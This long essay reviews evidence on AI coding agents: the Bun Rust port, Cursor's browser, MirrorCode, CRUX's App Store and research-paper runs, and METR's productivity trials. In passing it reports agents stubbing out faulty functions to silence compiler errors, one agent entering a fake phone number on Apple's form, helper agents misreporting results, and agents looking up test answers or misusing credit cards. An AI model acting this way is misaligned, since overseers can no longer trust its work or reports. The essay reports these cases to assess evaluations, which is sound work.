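Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used far more agents. Its *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026, describes a test of how far agents can get on projects that usually take human teams months. One project was a web browser built from scratch. In notes on the experiment, Willison explains that planning agents created the tasks and worker agents carried them out. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether the project was complete.

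Hundreds of agents worked at once for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. They used trillions of tokens, according to Cursor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models were much better than others at following instructions and staying focused over such long runs.

Cursor also lists a Windows 7 emulator of 1.2 million lines and an imitation of Excel with 1.6 million. These figures measure only the amount of code, and good programmers often improve a program by shortening it. Cursor claims that agents wrote a version of its video-rendering code that runs 25 times faster. This claim is more useful because anyone with both versions could time them.

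Shortly before Cursor announced its browser, FastRender, Willison predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He tried FastRender himself and published screenshots, and *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) is his interview with the engineer behind it. So at least one person outside the company has run the browser, whereas Kapoor and colleagues found that accounts of long agent runs often come only from the experimenters, with little independent verification.

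A useful browser has to display millions of badly written pages correctly, resist attacks and keep up with changing standards, and running it for an afternoon doesn't show whether it can. Cursor's judging agent could decide when the other agents should stop, but it could not replace users or a comparison with Chrome or Firefox.

### Bun, from Zig to Rust

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, and it is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version by hand in the programming language Zig in one year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the program into Rust, and in July he published a detailed account of the translation.

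He did it because of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to specify when the program releases each piece of memory. If they forget, the program slowly uses more and more memory, and if they release it too early, they get a use-after-free, the kind of bug Sanfilippo found in Redis. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and the language releases memory automatically.

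Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a deliberately limited task. The agents were to translate the old code almost literally, keeping the same architecture, changing behaviour as little as possible and leaving cleanup for later. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. There are about 60,000 tests, containing more than a million individual checks.

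Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for other agents. More agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.

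The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One caught a use-after-free bug that the Rust compiler had accepted. The new code released memory that a C library was still going to use, and Rust's checks don't cover C code.

At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. Some ran version-control commands that interfered with the others' work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He generally corrected the instructions instead of the code, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for problems. Willison calls the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

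Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after the full test suite had passed on all six platforms. He says that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked that the tests were running. The work used about 79 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions Cursor used, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The agents could see these tests and repeatedly corrected the code until it passed, so the test suite was a weaker check than hidden tests would have been. By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions that the tests missed, where something that worked in the old version broke in the new one. Sumner reports that his team has fixed them all.

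One regression came from a line that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. The Zig code updated a list of files inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the update in every version of the program, but the agents chose a form of Rust assertion that is removed from the version users receive. The update therefore worked for developers but silently stopped happening for users. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded that limit.

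The new code had also been in heavy use for three weeks by the time Sumner wrote about it. Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code on 17 June. Willison (2026) supports this, having found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner says that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change. He also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes. In one test, memory use after 2,000 repetitions of the same job was 6,745 megabytes with the old version and 609 with the new one.

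This is good evidence that the port worked, though most of it comes from an Anthropic employee using an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic also had a strong reason to want a reliable result, since Claude Code depends on Bun. On 8 July, ordinary Bun users could get the Rust version only as a preview, so it had a short record outside Claude Code.

The comparison also depends on how good the old program was. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls that Sumner had "beginner energy" when he joined the Zig community, took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, and got mediocre engineering results while learning a great deal. Kelley has an interest in defending Zig, but part of the improvement may still reflect weaknesses in Bun's old code that another team would have avoided in either language.

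### Why rewrites suit agents

Carlini's agents could compare their compiler's output with GCC's, unlike the people who wrote the first C compilers. They also had test suites that other people had built over many years. Sumner's agents had even more help, because they could read the program they were replacing. The builders of a new browser can consult published web standards and see how existing browsers display a page.

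With a reference program, agents can answer questions they would otherwise have to ask a person. Suppose a hotel group wants agents to rewrite its old booking system in a modern language. An agent may need to know how the system charges a guest with a weekly discount who leaves after five nights. It can enter such a booking in the old system and read the bill. It can also record the bills for ten thousand other bookings and turn them into automatic tests, which dozens of agents can use at once to find what still needs fixing.

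Somebody has to decide how a new system should behave, such as whether a hotel guest keeps a discount. The agent can suggest a rule, but no test can show that the hotel will be happy with it. Sanfilippo's array type for Redis was a new design, and he spent the first of its four months on the specification alone. Carlini and Sumner could skip most of that design work because earlier programmers had already done it.

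Lattner reached a similar conclusion from the compiler's code. According to Willison's summary, Lattner expects translating and rewriting code to become work for AI, and design to become more important. Epoch AI also considers software projects of this kind especially well suited to AI, because their precise specifications let agents keep improving a program until it meets them. Epoch AI left open whether AI could write a C compiler as good and efficient as the ones people use.

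A faithful copy can reproduce the original's mistakes. Sumner's agents copied an error in the Zig code that made the program write just past the end of a list. Rust's built-in checks stopped the program at that point, whereas the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have kept running and corrupted its memory. Anyone who wanted Bun to behave differently would also have had to specify the new behavior, and the old tests could not have checked it.

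### The missing human arm

None of the three builds had a human arm, a group of people doing the same job for comparison. The builders gave estimates instead.

| Build | Time | AI bill | Builders' view of the human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, 100,000 lines | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Many times the bill, even for Carlini alone |
| Browser, over 1 million lines | Close to a week | Trillions of tokens | Months for a team, for projects of this kind |
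| Bun, 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 | Three engineers for about a year |

Sumner is well qualified to estimate, since he wrote the first version of Bun and began it by translating another program by hand. To meet his estimate, three engineers working 220 days a year would each have to produce about 800 lines of working, tested translation per day. That is fast, so the estimate may be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out that rewrites often overrun because the original program keeps changing during the work. In its example, a rewrite estimated at nine months takes 18 if the team is lucky.

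A human team might also have found a shorter way, such as writing a conventional translation program for the repetitive parts or using AI tools itself, as any team would in 2026. These possibilities push the estimate in the other direction by an unknown amount.

The larger problem is that people would probably not have built the same thing. Sumner writes of the three-engineer rewrite, "We never would've done that". His plan was to stay with Zig, adopt stricter coding rules and keep fixing bugs one at a time. The human alternative to the Rust version was therefore a somewhat safer Zig version, with a year of new features that a rewrite would have delayed. A company that needed a new C compiler would probably start from existing open-source parts rather than from scratch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes some of its engineers' recent migrations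 as "otherwise-infeasible", so there is no human project to compare them with.

A partial comparison with human programmers would have been affordable. Sumner could have timed engineers translating thirty of Bun's 1,448 files, chosen at random, which would be about 11,000 lines at the average file length. This would have shown roughly how long the translation takes people, though not how long they need for the harder stage of getting all the files to work together.

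Builders can reply that this comparison is irrelevant to them. Sumner's users wanted a version of Bun that crashes less, and they got it. He was deciding whether to spend about $165,000 and 11 days on the rewrite, and a study of three hypothetical engineers would not have changed his decision. Carlini similarly invites readers to download the compiler and try it on their own C programs.

Someone paying for software is right to judge it by whether it works, and the Bun rewrite passes that test so far. By Carlini's own account, the C compiler does not pass as a replacement for GCC, and he built it to find the model's limits. But working software can't settle whether agents program better than people, because it doesn't show how people would have done on the same task.

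### MirrorCode, a rewrite that anyone can repeat

Epoch AI and METR have turned rebuilding existing software into a test with many tasks and repeated attempts. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the first results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full version has 25 programs, including command-line utilities, tools for biologists and programming-language interpreters.

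Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a task in which the agent has to recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original any number of times and see its output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. The setup resembles Carlini's use of GCC. It is harder than the Bun port because the agent has to work out the program's structure.

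The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, and one wrong character in any test means failure. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests, because an agent that saw them all could store the answers in a table instead of writing a real program. It also scores the code on a separate machine without the original, so the agent can't pass by calling it. When the researchers told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded with the current set-up.

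Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, when the test launched in June 2026. An agent worked on one large task for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed the most complex tasks. In September, Epoch AI still described the test as not fully solved.

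The current leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs. Agents rebuild 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, and try every task three times, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. A model's score therefore rests on 90 attempts, including failures, and supports a claim about how often the model succeeds, which none of the three builds can do. The result for any one task is much less certain. By the Clopper–Pearson method, three successes out of three are compatible with a success rate as low as 29%.

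A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter objected that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture, so agents can solve them in small pieces, many of them similar to functions seen in training. The commenter also thought that the easiest tasks had inflated the 56%. Epoch AI replied that an agent without the source code has to devise an architecture for the entire program. Both points can be true, since a toolkit with forty separate commands needs some architecture, but far less than a browser.

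The original programs are open source, so the models have probably also seen them in training. Epoch AI tested for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs for which it found no such signs and failed on some for which it did, so memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

MirrorCode still has no human comparison group. Its best-known example is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code, which Opus 4.7 rebuilt in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under MirrorCode's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably considers the copy near-perfect. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. Timing even one engineer on the task would have narrowed that range.

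## Single runs designed as tests: an iPhone app and two research papers

Large builds are repeatable in MirrorCode because it uses programs whose output a machine can check character by character. Few engineering jobs can be checked this way, and hardly anyone can afford to run a week-long project ninety times. CRUX (short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) instead tries to get better evidence from a single long run. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University lead the group, whose members come from universities, government, industry and nonprofits. The group fixes the task in advance, notes each time a person helps the agent, and reads the record of what the agent did. CRUX published two such studies in 2026. In one, an agent got an app into Apple's App Store. In the other, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and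 the papers' authors rejected both results.

### Open-world evaluations

CRUX calls its method open-world evaluation, and Kapoor and colleagues give five criteria for it:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks, so researchers can study each closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
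- The researchers judge the agent mainly by analysing its logs in depth, and don't rely on an average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Carlini's C compiler qualifies even though the agents worked in a closed environment, because it was one long task with some human help.

CRUX runs so few tasks because it aims to measure the upper limit of what agents can do, as Kapoor and colleagues describe it, rather than their average performance. To find that limit, researchers can give one attempt a generous budget and remove incidental obstacles. One success shows only that the limit is at least that high, and a failure may be due to the harness.

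Kapoor and colleagues concede several other weaknesses. Nobody can repeat such a run exactly, and judging the result takes a lot of experts' time. The logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so even careful readers will miss things. The internet also changes, so next year's agent may find a solution online that this year's could not.

### A breathing app for the iPhone

For its first run, reported in spring 2026, CRUX asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers already knew that agents could write code and were more interested in the publishing process. Apple requires developers to sign the app digitally, supply screenshots and a description, post a privacy policy on the web, answer compliance questions and pass a review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and had a virtual Mac and its own accounts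 with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The run would succeed if the app appeared in the store. The researchers also counted how often they had to help.

People spent $50 and about eight hours preparing the computer and the accounts. The team then held two rehearsals without submitting anything to Apple. In the real run, which cost about $25, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, post the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything.

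Apple took ten days to approve the app. The agent checked for a decision every five minutes, and these checks account for nearly all of the roughly $1,000 bill. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every half hour, which means much of the bill comes from the researchers' choice of a shorter interval. Partway through, without prompting, the agent passed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

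People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or the set-up. For example, Apple blocks software from approving certain security prompts, and a person had to agree to the final release. OpenClaw also crashed once, and someone restarted it. The one avoidable intervention came when the agent could not find login details that the team had given it earlier. It asked for help, and a team member suggested reusing them. The agent then found a stored access key that let it continue without logging in.

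Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call. That choice is reasonable if the question is what the model can do. But a shop owner who wanted an app and had nobody to restart the harness would have been stuck.

### What a pass would have hidden

Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent entered one reserved for fiction. It could have asked the team for a real number, as it had asked about the login details. Apple approved the app, and the researchers found the fake number only when they reviewed the logs.

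The team may have encouraged this. Because models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, the team had told the agent about the test and explained that it would count avoidable requests for help. They wanted to make clear that some requests, such as for help with login puzzles, were fine. The agent may have concluded that making up a number was better than asking for one.

The app has faults too. Its sound switch does nothing, and a screenshot in its store listing has obvious formatting errors. A test that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have counted the run as a complete success. These faults matter for a comparison with people because a competent developer who tried the app once would probably have noticed the dead switch.

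The run shows that an agent with a well-prepared computer could get a simple app into the store almost by itself in early 2026. It doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, and no one timed a developer doing the same job. The eight hours of preparation are needed only once, so a spammer could use the same setup for thousands of apps. CRUX notified Apple's security team four weeks before publishing.

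A later test of the same harness gives some idea of how often agents fail. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that the OpenClaw Foundation gave agents 100 everyday tasks in November, with short requests and realistic clutter such as emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Even with the leading models, agents did not fully complete about four in ten tasks. Publishing an app is a different kind of job, so this is not the success rate for the App Store run, but it is a reason not to read too much into a single success.

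### Two questions without published answers

In its second study, from the summer of 2026, CRUX tested whether agents can do AI research. Much of that research is writing and running code, but nobody knows at the start which code is worth writing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize the two usual tests. Automatic scoring works only when the researcher already has a number to improve. The other test, submitting AI-written papers to a conference, relies on erratic reviewing. When the leading AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, which is the selection effect again.

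Their alternative is the shadow evaluation. Researchers give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the "personas" of language models, meaning their habitual styles and ways of behaving. The agent had to test whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

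The other paper was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. A hospital might use one to predict which patients will be readmitted, and the predictions could get worse unnoticed as the mix of patients changed. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped, before anyone knew the actual outcomes, but ignore harmless changes such as a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

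Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for renting graphics processors, and web access. CRUX extended the five-day deadline to six days. People also worked around an OpenClaw bug that kept crashing sessions, and asked both agents to rewrite their papers to be more readable.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

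### Good engineering and poor judgement

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, got reviews of their drafts by email and put together complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Before the study, nearly all of the twelve co-authors CRUX surveyed expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither did.

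The agents also reported their results honestly. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. CRUX found no sign of the rule-breaking that produced the best scores in the flight experiment.

The research itself was poor, and Kirgis and colleagues trace this to five failures:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | The personas agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words |
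| Uncreative response to criticism | The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
| Failure to start again | The TabPFN agent gave up six approaches within 14 hours and kept to a negative conclusion for the rest of the run |
| Poor sense of time and money | Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared itself finished seven hours early |
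| Drift from instructions | The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both papers broke the nine-page limit |

The TabPFN agent's paper shows how these failures combine. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, mostly on data it had altered artificially, and none gave a good alarm. It then argued that no such signal could work. Nguyen agreed from his own experience that the signals it tried don't work, but he called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't rule out all the others.

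Both authors found the agents' first ideas similar to their own early ones. The agents fell behind later, when those ideas failed and they had to find a better test or a new approach. CRUX's members disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The task may also have contributed, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had not found an answer.

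### How far to trust the rejections

The failures might have been specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, so the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and contributed nothing new. But it improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed naturally.

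A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary of the study, argued that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough seem like jobs for the harness. That is a fair point about some of the failures, since a few lines of code could enforce a page limit. In the Codex run, the harness restarted the agent and gave it a fresh review whenever it stopped with time and money left, but the paper was still poor. This suggests that better project management alone would not have been enough, though CRUX had spent less effort adapting that harness than the first one.

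The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answers of their own. In a remark he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could miss his point and still do good research, so he faced the same difficulty as Dogan, who judged an agent's design by its likeness to one she favoured. But many of the graders' complaints don't depend on taste. The circular measurement of traits is a flaw regardless of who points it out, and the agents' own AI reviewers also raised it. Those AI reviewers can't settle the matter, though, because both papers were bad and nobody knows whether the reviewers would have accepted a good one.

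CRUX disclosed its leanings. Its core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, and one of its members, Stephan Rabanser, is an author of the original TabPFN paper. The group published the graders' reviews so that others can check its reading of them.

The comparison with people is weaker than the scores suggest, because the original authors had spent far longer on their papers and used far more computing, and nobody graded their papers alongside the agents'. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This makes it unlikely that a larger budget would have saved the papers, but it doesn't show that a researcher new to the question would have written a better paper in six days.

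### Six recommendations

After the App Store run, Kapoor and colleagues made six recommendations for anyone who runs a test of this kind:

1. State which ability the test measures. Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser drew opposite reactions partly because some readers were judging how long agents could work productively and others were judging the product. One user complained that the compiler could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners.
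2. Let people clear incidental obstacles, and record when, why and how they did so.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent while it works, perhaps with a second agent that flags anything odd. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.
5. Rehearse first, to find faults in the set-up.
6. Report the cost with the result.

CRUX did not fully meet its own standard. It had no live monitor during the App Store run, which is why the invented phone number reached Apple. In the second study, it withheld the detailed logs of the TabPFN run because the original paper was not yet public.

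### What careful design can repair

These precautions fix several of the problems with the programmers' anecdotes. Dogan's readers had to guess how many attempts she had made and how much her prompt gave away, whereas CRUX chose its tasks beforehand and reported its pilot runs and the help it gave. It also published two rejections as prominently as its success, so readers are less likely to see only the attempts that worked. In the survey, taken before the research runs, the co-authors' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent would write a paper its graders would at least weakly accept, so nobody can claim that the whole group knew the outcome all along.

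Africa and Nguyen decided what counted as good research after seeing the agents' papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test built on open scientific problems, addresses this weakness by grading agents against criteria that each problem's author specifies and breaks down into detailed questions.

However carefully the runs were designed, one app and two papers are far too few to give a success rate, and collecting more opinions about the same work doesn't help. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers wrote 20 reviews of five papers by an autonomous agent, and the researchers treat the reviews as repeated assessments of those five papers.

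Researchers can study many runs and still examine the logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs on nine sets of tasks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. The researchers searched the logs with a language model's help and found agents looking for the test online instead of solving the task, or misusing credit cards when booking flights. Testing at this scale requires each task to be short and cheap.

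CRUX's results also don't show which model is better, because the models did such different tasks. The older model, Opus 4.6, published an app, while Opus 4.8 wrote a paper that its grader rejected.

The verdict on Opus 4.8 may also be out of date. By July, Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 16.1% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, about twice as many as Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Scale Labs now lists Opus 5.5 at 21.25%. Progress on freelance projects doesn't guarantee better research judgement, so Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their study with newer models and more papers.

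## Programmers with AI against programmers without it

CRUX's agents worked almost alone, but most programmers who use agents stay involved. They describe a task, review and correct the agent's work, and often finish it by hand. Several research groups have measured how much these programmers gain over people who work without AI. The results can't show whether an agent alone would beat a person, because the programmer's skill is part of every measurement.

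### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on large, mature projects they had contributed to for five years on average. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 246 tasks that took about two hours each.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. One task was to stop a text-processing function from counting each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it, was assigned to work without it, and finished in 24 minutes. Mike Judge ran much the same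 experiment on himself, but METR's had more people and more tasks.

Earlier field studies reported that AI raised output by 14 to 51%, measured in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that someone must merge into a project's code). These counts can rise without more work being done, because AI tends to write longer code and people may split one job into several pull requests. METR avoided the problem by fixing the list of jobs before the coin flip and measuring the time each one took.

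METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When the coin allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor's editor, which has a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own times, including the time they spent on corrections after a colleague's review, and recorded their screens. The effect of AI is

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The researchers estimated S with a statistical model that used each developer's forecast as a measure of the job's difficulty, so that an unlucky run of hard jobs on one side would matter less. S came out at +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The developers were slower with AI, but they believed the opposite, even after they had finished the work. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result were:

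| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the evidence for a slowdown is only moderate. The evidence against the 20% saving the developers thought they had made is much stronger.

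The developers could ignore the AI on any job that allowed it. If they had used it only where it saved time, those jobs would have taken, at worst, about as long as the jobs that didn't allow it. So they must have misjudged where it would help, or used it for reasons other than saving time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and could not decide on the other ten. They also warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The projects in their study averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew them extremely well, so there was less for an AI to add. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI finished 56% faster, but they were writing a very basic web server from scratch and could see the tests.

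### Nineteen jobs in one project

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, described his part in the trial on his blog, domenic.me. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. On weekends in March and April 2025 he worked through 19 tasks in 31.25 hours, nine with AI allowed and ten without.

Two of his jobs with AI took far longer than he had estimated. Speeding up a slow test run took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and writing a batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour. Together they took more than a quarter of his time in the trial. He considered whether AI had got the harder jobs by chance, but decided against arguing from his own cases. His estimates were wrong in both directions with and without AI, and the trial averaged over many jobs so that nobody would have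 to guess how any one job might otherwise have gone.

His account better shows how an expert can lose time. Cursor's agent didn't follow the conventions in neighbouring test files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. After several rounds, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then make a bizarre mistake, and he would start a new session. The models were also surprisingly bad at following published web standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that the current standard doesn't contain, because older rules of the same kind had one. When Denicola objected, it produced long arguments for keeping the constant.

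In retrospect he was not surprised that AI was "a drag on velocity, while subjectively feeling like a speedup". Getting the agent to do a repetitive job with as little help as possible was like a game, and more fun than typing similar code over and over. On the jobs without AI he simply wrote code he understood. This suggests one reason the developers kept choosing a tool that slowed them down, though the other 15 may have had different ones.

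Some critics blamed the slowdown on the developers' inexperience, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Denicola had little practice with agents himself, but he doubted that inexperience mattered much, because the agent was easy to learn. He thought the size of the code base, the developers' expertise and the unreliability of the models mattered more. He also thought that working with one agent at a time was the wrong method. If he wanted maximum speed, he would write detailed descriptions of all nine jobs, start an agent on each and review the results as they came in, so that one agent getting stuck for half an hour would not hold him up.

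### A second trial, and the people who stayed away

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and younger. The participants worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code bases and could use the latest tools, which increasingly meant agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 and said in the same post that they were unreliable.

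| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. But METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even if paid, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. Those who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50% of them said they had held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

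An invented example shows how this affects the result. A developer has ten jobs to do this month. Six take two hours each, with or without AI, and the other four each take five hours by hand and one hour with AI. All ten would take 32 hours by hand and 16 with AI, so AI halves her working time. If she submits only the first six jobs, the trial compares two hours with two hours and shows no gain. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the jobs she submitted, but the trial provides no information about the four she kept.

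The lower pay probably made this worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers earned less for doing tedious work without AI. METR considers the developers' higher expectations of AI the main cause, but the two changes happened together, so the data can't separate their effects.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a job if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If people abandon the longest jobs, the average time for work without AI leaves those jobs out, which makes working by hand look faster than it is.

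Parallel agents also make a job's duration hard to define. If a developer gives an agent a job at nine, does something else until ten and then needs 15 minutes to check the result, the job took either 15 minutes or 75, depending on how they count. Counting the waiting time hides most of the time saved. The first trial hardly had this problem, because Denicola and the others mostly worked with one agent at a time.

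METR concluded that its figures probably understate the gain for these developers, and that they were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. Two of the problems it lists don't clearly lead to an understatement. Some developers said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI. Some had also begun to choose different jobs because of AI, so the time saved on those jobs may be worth less than it seems.

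In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data to estimate how much the missing jobs could matter. The speed-up was 6% over the whole sample, 12% on jobs where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. Assuming that half of the relevant work was missing and resembled these better cases, TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20%, and described this figure as rough and deliberately high. But AI may save more time on the missing jobs than on any in the data. One developer mentioned jobs that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, a saving of 90%, and had kept them out of the trial.

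### What programmers report about themselves

With the trial in trouble, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about speed and value separately. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of spending days on it by hand, but this adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

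The median respondent said AI had tripled the speed of their work. METR asked about the gain in value in three different ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

The estimate for March 2025 is a good reason for caution, because that month falls within METR's first trial, in which developers were measurably slower with AI. The respondents were mostly different people doing different work, so many of them may really have gained from AI. But the trial's participants made the same kind of estimate at the end of the study, and they were off by about 40 percentage points even though they had timed their own tasks.

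The sample also has problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to spend time on a long survey about AI. METR's own staff replied at a far higher rate and reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff know how badly people judge their own speed and have adjusted for it, but it also considers that the staff may have over-adjusted or do different work.

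METR then examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of another two, whose descriptions didn't fit what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, although METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

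The answers provide some evidence. People's replies to the different questions about value agreed moderately well, and METR doesn't find an average gain of this size implausible. Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and partly because employers, not employees, receive most of the benefit.

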